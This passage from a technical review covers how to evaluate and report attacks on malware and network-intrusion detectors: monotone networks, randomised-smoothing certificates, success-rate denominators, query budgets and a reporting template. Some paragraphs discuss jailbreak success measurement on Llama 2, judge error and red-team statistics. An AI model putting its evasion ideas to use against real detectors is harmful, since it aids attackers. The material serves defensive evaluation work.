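The first step of the proof fails if the attacker can lower a feature. EMBER, a standard set of features for Windows files, includes the share of each character in the file's readable text, and an attacker can lower that share by adding other text. With EMBER features, the monotone network withstood attacks on 71.5% of samples, compared with 82.0% for the ordinary network.

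Combining features can sometimes restore the guarantee. If an attacker replaces calls to the Windows function CreateFile with calls to CreateFileEx, one count falls and the other rises, but their sum stays the same. Gimenez and colleagues trained a network called ERDALT to learn such combinations from examples of attacks. It reached 93.0% AUC with EMBER features and withstood attacks on 96.0% of samples. The proof applies only if the training examples include every change an attacker can make and none of those changes lowers a learned combination. The successful attacks on the other 4% show that at least one of these conditions did not hold.

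*More Is Never Less* reduces the loss of accuracy with an Android detector called MalSets. It converts each feature of an app into a list of numbers and keeps the largest number in each position across all the features. Adding a feature can raise a maximum but never lower it, so harmless strings cannot dilute the evidence as they do when a detector averages the features. A final layer without negative weights turns the maxima into a malware score. Only that layer has to be monotone, so the rest of the network can learn without that constraint.

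The table compares ordinary and monotone versions of four designs on 30 months of apps from Google Play. F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Design | F1, ordinary | F1, monotone |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (DREBIN) | 30.5% | 23.6% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1% | 23.9% |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5% | 13.1% |
| Network that keeps the maxima (MalSets is the monotone version) | 48.1% | 38.4% |

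A white-box attack that could add as many as 100 pieces of harmless code evaded the ordinary versions on 96.5% to 100% of the malware they had caught, but it never evaded a monotone version.

Monthly retraining on a sample of newly labelled apps that included attacked malware reduced the ordinary versions' disadvantage. The ordinary version of the MalSets design reached an F1 of 36.7%, close to the 38.4% of MalSets. The attack still succeeded on 24.5% of the malware that the ordinary version had caught.

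Some of the loss is unavoidable with a given set of features, because a monotone detector cannot flag malware without also flagging any harmless app that has all the same features. According to *More Is Never Less*, this overlap affects 32% of malware when the detector uses only 10,000 selected features, and 3% when it uses all features. The proof also doesn't cover an attacker who removes malicious features while keeping the malware working, as in the toy Android example where the attacker deleted a leftover string.

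### Voting on random pieces of a file

Randomised smoothing builds a new detector around an existing one by running it on many randomly altered copies of the input and taking a vote. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) applies this to files by deleting bytes at random.

Suppose the attacker replaces r bytes. If the smoothing deletes each byte with probability q, it deletes all r replaced bytes with probability qʳ. Whenever that happens, the original and the attacker's version leave the same remains and get the same vote. The share of "malicious" votes can therefore differ between the two files by at most 1 − qʳ. If the original gets a share μ of the votes, the majority is safe as long as

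μ − (1 − qʳ) > ½, or r < log(1.5 − μ) / log q.

With q = 99.5% and μ = 95%, the proof covers replacement of any 119 bytes. The same formula covers any mixture of replaced, inserted and deleted bytes. The detector can run only a limited number of votes, so it uses a conservative estimate of μ, and the certificate has a small, stated chance of being wrong. If the vote is too close, the detector abstains.

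Huang and colleagues applied the method to MalConv, a neural network that detects Windows malware. The detector classified 91% of test files correctly with a certificate covering edits of up to 128 bytes. Each certificate took on the order of 1,000 runs of the detector, whereas trying every possible edit would take more than 10³⁰⁸. The certificate covers broken files as well as working ones, so it also holds for an attacker whose edited program must still run.

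The certificate's main limit is the number of edits it covers. A limit of 128 bytes exceeds the 13 bytes that sufficed for most files in the attack on Gmail's file-type router, but malware authors can append a million bytes. For a majority vote to withstand a million inserted bytes, q, the probability of deleting each byte, would have to be about 99.99993%. On average, that would leave the detector less than one byte of a one-megabyte file to read. Huang and colleagues can certify more edits to malicious files by requiring fewer votes to flag a file, but this causes more false alarms.

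### Certified rates beside attack results

A smoothed detector can do well in tests without having a sound certificate. Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) smoothed a Windows detector in *Towards Certified Malware Detection* and ran it on malware that a tool had rewritten without changing its behaviour. It caught 99.86% of the files, but the unprotected detector caught 99.80%, so the rewriting was a weak test. Their certificate uses a formula for Gaussian noise added to every feature, but the smoothing blanks out groups of features and adds noise to only some of the others, so the formula doesn't justify the guarantee.

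*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) reports certified rates for language models that classify traffic records. Its method adds noise only to features an attacker sets directly, such as ports and the number of packets sent. On the CIC-IDS-2018 dataset, one model abstained on 8% of records with this noise, compared with 68% when every feature had noise. Much of the improvement came from matching the noise to the model's training. When Li trained a separate model for noise on every feature, the narrower noise certified only 4 to 19 percentage points more records.

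The traffic rates in the table are for an attacker who can change each of these features by up to 0.05 on a normalised scale. There is one rate for each of two language models.

| Detector | Changes covered | Certified rate | Attack result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalSets (*More Is Never Less*) | Any additions | All malware it detects | No evasions |
| Monotone network (Gimenez and colleagues) | Any edits that cannot lower its 40 features | All malware it detects | No evasions in 200 samples |
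| Traffic, CIC-IDS-2018 (Li) | 14 features | 69.4% and 55.0% of records | Transfer attacks consistent with the certificates |
| Traffic, HIKARI-2021 (Li) | 25 features | 65.0% and 100% of records | The same |
| Traffic, RT-IoT2022 (Li) | 27 features | 3.0% and 3.6% of records | The same |

The certified rates for traffic include harmless records, so they don't measure the share of intrusions that can't evade detection. A low rate doesn't show that evasions exist, since most records without a certificate may be undecided. On RT-IoT2022, at a smaller distance, doubling the number of noisy training copies raised one certified rate from 4% to 76% and the other from 10% to 69%.

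The proof also leaves out some changes a real intruder would cause. Sending more packets changes averages over the whole connection, such as the mean time between packets. Li classes many such averages as only indirectly controllable and holds them fixed. An intruder's altered traffic can therefore fall outside the certified set even if every directly controlled feature stays within its limit. Also adding noise to those averages would extend the proof to such traffic, but the detector would probably abstain more often.

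## Measuring and reporting the result

Two testers can run the same attacks on the same detector and report different success rates because they count the results differently. Suppose a detector flags 270 of 300 malicious files before any attack. A tester then runs three attacks on those 270, and each attack returns one altered version of each file.

| Attack | Altered files that pass the detector | Of those, files that no longer work | Valid evasions |
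|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 30 | 90 |
| B | 90 | 9 | 81 |
| C | 60 | 6 | 54 |

For 135 of the files, at least one attack produced a valid evasion.

### What to divide by

Attack A's success rate could be anything from 30% to 44%:

| Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|
| Valid evasions, out of all 300 files | 90/300 = 30% |
| Valid evasions, out of the 270 files first detected | 90/270 = 33% |
| The same, leaving out the 30 files the attack broke | 90/240 = 37.5% |
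| Valid evasions plus the 30 files missed from the start, out of all 300 | 120/300 = 40% |
| Every altered file that passes, out of the 270 | 120/270 = 44% |

Li and colleagues divide by the number of malware files initially detected, which separates the effect of the attack from the detector's ordinary misses. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026), another malware study, divides by the number of files submitted. An operator who wants to know how much malware gets through in total needs the 40%, because a file that passes unaltered still does harm. Readers can convert between these rates if the tester publishes the counts.

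Both the 37.5% and the 44% come from handling invalid outputs incorrectly. A file that no longer works is a failed attack, so it belongs in the denominator but not among the successes. If testers could leave such files out of the denominator, an attack that broke every difficult file and evaded detection with the rest would score 100%.

The check that decides whether an attack succeeded also makes mistakes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the expected result for a single attempt per input:

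measured rate = (real successes recognised) × (true rate) + (failures wrongly accepted) × (1 − true rate).

Suppose attacks on two systems each succeed half the time. On the first system, the judge recognises 90% of successes and wrongly accepts 30% of failures, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the second, it recognises 76% of successes and wrongly accepts 16% of failures, so the measured rate is 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both systems, so its overall accuracy doesn't reveal this difference. Testers should measure how often the judge misses successes and how often it accepts failures, separately for each system.

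Dividing by the number of files detected before the attack can also mislead when comparing detectors. Suppose a second detector flags only 180 of the 300 files, and the three attacks get 72 of those past it. The attack success rate of 40% looks better than the 50% for the first detector, but the second detector catches only 108 files under attack, while the first catches 135. Li and colleagues therefore compare models on the malware that all of them detect at the same false positive rate. That comparison leaves out every file the weaker detector misses, so the tester should also report the share of all malware caught under attack, which is 45% for the first detector and 36% for the second.

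Success rates also become unstable when a detector catches few samples to begin with. *More Is Never Less* avoids averaging monthly success rates in one experiment because some detectors caught only a handful of samples in a month.

### Counting each file once

The three attacks succeed on 33%, 30% and 20% of the detected files, an average of 28%. But half of the files have a known evasion, and an attacker needs only one per file. Let sₐ(x) be 1 if attack a found a valid evasion of file x, and 0 if it did not. The per-sample worst case over n files is

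success rate = (1/n) Σₓ maxₐ sₐ(x).

The formula takes the best result for each file and then averages over the files. Averaging first and then choosing the best attack gives 33%. Carlini and colleagues recommend the per-sample calculation, although they say that the best single attack often comes close to it. Here the best single attack is 17 points lower because the attacks succeed on different files. Adding a weak attack can never lower the per-sample rate, although it does lower the average across attacks.

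Repeated attempts also raise the success rate, as they do against randomised defences. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison of two jailbreaks on Llama 2 13B, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The first attack counted as a success if the best of 392 responses was harmful, while the second was given a single attempt.

Chouldechova and colleagues then sent plain requests, with no jailbreak, 50 times each to the smaller Llama 2 7B with very random sampling. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88%, though with a different judge. A tester who allows an attack many attempts should therefore try the unaltered input the same number of times.

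### What zero successes can show

Suppose an attack fails on all 300 files in a test. If its true success rate on files of this kind is p, the chance of 300 failures in a row is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

If an attack has a 1% chance of success on each of 300 independent trials, the chance of seeing no successes is about 4.9%. A true rate above 1% would therefore have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time, so the 95% upper bound after no successes is about 1%. For n trials with no successes, this bound is approximately 3/n, known as the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that keeping the chance of a misleading clean result below 5% takes 299 trials if the true rate is 1%, and about 3,000 if it is 0.1%.

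The bound covers only the attack that the tester ran, because p is the share of files on which that attack would succeed, not the share for which an evasion exists. An attack whose gradient is always zero would also fail 300 times, and its success rate would be below 1% even if every file had a reachable evasion.

A failed attack is stronger evidence that a system is safe when the attack succeeds much more often against unsafe systems than against safe ones. In one of Kaur's examples, a full attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptably safe ones, so a single failed campaign divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of the safe systems, a failure would divide the odds by only 1.5. To estimate the success rate against unsafe systems, the tester has to run the attack on systems known to be vulnerable.

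The calculation also assumes independent trials. If the 300 files come from 30 malware families with ten members each, the results within a family will tend to agree. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the sample size by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of files per family and ρ is the correlation within a family. With ρ = 0.1, the 300 files carry about as much information as 158 independent ones, which roughly doubles the bound. An expert who tries 100 prompts, choosing each in light of the last, has likewise run one trial and not 100.

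Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 shows why the unit matters. It reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% of prompts. But the testers drew five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't report how many of those were harmful, so readers can't work out how often a user would receive a harmful response.

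### Plotting success against search effort

For each file, the tester should record how many queries the attack had used when it first found a valid evasion, or that it never found one. These records give the success rate at every smaller budget without another run. The invented results for attack A might look like this:

| Query limit per file | Valid evasions, out of 270 | Total queries | Queries per evasion |
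|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27 (10%) | 25,650 | 950 |
| 1,000 | 81 (30%) | 213,300 | 2,633 |
| 10,000 | 90 (33%) | 1,845,000 | 20,500 |
| 20,000 | 90 (33%) | 3,645,000 | 40,500 |

The curve of evasions against the query limit levels off at 33%. At that point, more of the same search is no longer helping, but evasions remain, since attacks B and C evade the detector on 45 files where A never does. A curve can also level off and then rise again, as it did on the botnet data when the tester doubled the search length a second time. Carlini and colleagues advise doubling the number of steps to check for a plateau, but they also cite a case where gradient descent needed a million steps.

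The same records also show how many queries attack A uses per evasion. Its 90 successful searches used 500 queries on average, and *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* reports an average of this kind. But that average leaves out the 180 failures, which use nearly all the queries. With the failures included and a limit of 10,000 queries per file, attack A uses 20,500 queries per evasion. An attacker who gives up on each file after 1,000 queries loses nine evasions but cuts the queries per evasion by 87%. If the tester publishes the result for every file, readers can find the stopping point that takes the fewest queries per evasion.

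Cinà and colleagues explain that step counts alone are not enough to compare attacks, because one step can take one pass through the model, two, or many more if the attack tunes its own settings. Their AttackBench counts every forward pass, which computes the model's output, and every backward pass, which computes a gradient. A tester should report these passes separately from queries to a live system, which an operator can limit or block. The report should also include the computing time and the hours people spent adapting the attack.

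### Comparing an attack with a large pool

The best possible attack result is unknown for most models, so researchers compare each attack with the best result from a large pool of attacks. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2022) builds such a pool by splitting known attacks into parts and recombining them. Its four losses, three ways of weighting features, three measures of perturbation size, four optimisers and two steps that can each be included or left out give 576 attacks, of which eight were already known.

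For each budget, they took the model's lowest accuracy under any attack in the pool. They scored each attack by the area between its accuracy curve and the curve of these minimums, so a smaller area means a stronger attack. No attack was best throughout. In one test on handwritten digits, the ten best attacks on an ordinary network had a median rank of 445 on an adversarially trained one. Success against undefended models is therefore a poor reason to choose an attack for testing a defence.

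Sheatsley and colleagues choose the best attack at each budget, not for each input, so their method would give 33% in the invented example instead of 50%. AttackBench and *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) instead take the smallest successful change for each input. Scionis and colleagues also show that a tester doesn't need to run the whole pool. Small selections of attacks, limited to 12,000 passes per image, scored at least 98% of the full pool's result on 13 image defences not used in the selection. These scores are relative to the pool, so an attack can score 100% and still miss any evasions that the whole pool misses.

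A separate curve should show how the results change with the size of the permitted change. When Scionis and colleagues varied the limit under one measure of size, 17 of 20 defences for small images moved at least five places in the ranking. Which defence appears best can therefore depend on the limit chosen, if only one is tested.

Sheatsley and colleagues also tried a combined budget that adds the size of the change to the computing time multiplied by a chosen weight. The sum is useful for ranking attacks under one set of priorities, but readers with other priorities need the tester to report the two quantities separately as well.

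### Why harmless inputs belong in the test

A detector that flags every file catches all 300 malicious files before and after any attack, so its attack success rate is zero even though it is useless. A test that contains only malicious files can't distinguish it from a robust detector.

Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, kept harmless traffic in their test of two intrusion detectors, one a set of boosted decision trees and the other a fine-tuned language model. Each test set held 15,000 altered attack flows (records of network connections) and 15,000 unaltered harmless ones. To alter the attack flows, they moved each one's changeable features part of the way towards the average harmless flow.

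At a strength of 20%, the F1 score of the trees fell from 0.997 to 0.619, while the language model's fell only from 0.994 to 0.968. The language model wrongly flagged just 0.8% of harmless flows, so it wasn't catching attacks by flagging everything. (That rate stayed the same at every strength because the harmless flows never changed.)

The same measure exposed a failure when the researchers moved both detectors to a different network, with no attacker altering the traffic. Each detector caught 87% of the attacks there, so the two would have looked equally good on a test set containing only attacks. But the trees flagged 27% of harmless flows, and the language model flagged 78%.

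At full strength, the attack gave all 15,000 flows the same values for every feature it could change. The trees passed all of them and the language model flagged all of them. Atif and Ali based no claim on this result because they recognised that it was one decision repeated 15,000 times, not a large sample. Even at lower strengths, the 15,000 flows contained only about 8,350 distinct records, so a confidence interval based on 15,000 trials would be too narrow.

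The results also need correcting before anyone reads them as a curve of F1 score against attack budget. The trees' F1 score rises from 0.619 at a strength of 20% to 0.820 at 40%, but an attacker who may move flows by up to 40% can stop at 20%, so the score for that attacker is at most 0.619. A tester should carry the best attack found at smaller budgets forward to larger ones.

Some of the altered flows that Atif and Ali test may be impossible for an intruder to produce. Counting impossible evasions makes a detector look less robust than it is, so this is a reason to treat their results as a lower bound on robustness, not as the upper bound they claim.

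Evaluators also have to judge a false positive rate against the amount of ordinary traffic. The trees wrongly flag 0.57% of harmless flows, and in the balanced test more than 99% of their alarms are correct. If only one flow in 1,000 were an attack, a million flows would produce about 5,700 false alarms and 1,000 real ones, so only 15% of alarms would be correct.

Testers should fix the false positive rate before comparing detectors, because a more sensitive threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), another intrusion study, recommends testing on unfamiliar attacks at a realistic fixed rate and reporting each training run separately. It also recommends removing duplicate flows before splitting the data into training and test sets. Its results suggest that robustness to altered versions of known attacks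 is weak evidence of robustness to new kinds of attack. One of its models detected 94.6% of altered flows in the worst case, but only 22.8% of flows from attack families left out of its training.

### The 2019 checklist

Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for evaluations in 2019, when the tests of most new defences soon turned out to be flawed. Each item came from a defence that had been broken, and checking that item would have revealed the flaw. They warned readers not to follow the list blindly, because a useless defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences of the time failed at least one.

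Recent work still misses several of its main items:

| Item from 2019 | Recent omission or failure |
|---|---|
| Adapt the attack to the defence | Atif and Ali used one fixed attack on both detectors |
| Check that larger budgets never reduce success | Their published curves rise and fall |
| Check that iterative attacks beat one-step attacks | Alevcan and colleagues reported the opposite in 2026 |
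| Combine attacks input by input | The 2026 tool AURORA uses the most effective single attack for each type of goal |
| Plot success against the size of the change | RobustBench ranks image defences at one fixed size, according to Scionis and colleagues |
| Describe the attack fully and release the code | Chouldechova and colleagues often found unclear definitions of success, with the calculation missing from the code |

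The checklist has no items on invalid outputs or sampling error, which matter more for malware and language models than they did for large sets of images. Reports also often omit basic counts. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier AI models, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and denominator.

### A reporting template

The template below adds those items and uses the invented figures as an example. The tester should publish the record for each file with the completed template so that readers can recalculate the rates using another denominator or budget.

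| Item to report | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Claim and threat model | Malware authors may add content to a file but not remove any; full access to the detector |
| System tested | Detector version 4.1, including its file clean-up step; threshold fixed before the attacks |
| False positives | 10 of 2,000 harmless files (0.5%) |
| Malicious samples | 300 files from 30 families, duplicates removed |
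| Detected before the attack | 270 of 300 (90%) |
| Attacks and settings | A, B and C, each adapted to the detector; 20,000 queries per file; one run each |
| Check on the attacks | Each evades an older detector with known weaknesses |
| Validity test | Each altered file run in a sandbox beside its original |
| Invalid outputs that passed | A 30, B 9, C 6; counted as failures |
| Valid evasions by attack | A 90, B 81, C 54, out of 270 |
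| Per-sample worst case | 135 of 270 (50%; 95% interval 44% to 56% if files are independent) |
| Detection under attack | 135 of 300 (45%) |
| Success by query limit, attack A | 10% at 100; 30% at 1,000; 33% at 10,000 and at 20,000 |
| Cost, attack A | 3,645,000 queries including failures; 9 hours on one graphics processor; 40 hours of expert work |
| Files still detected | Absence of an evasion proved for 0; undecided for 135 |
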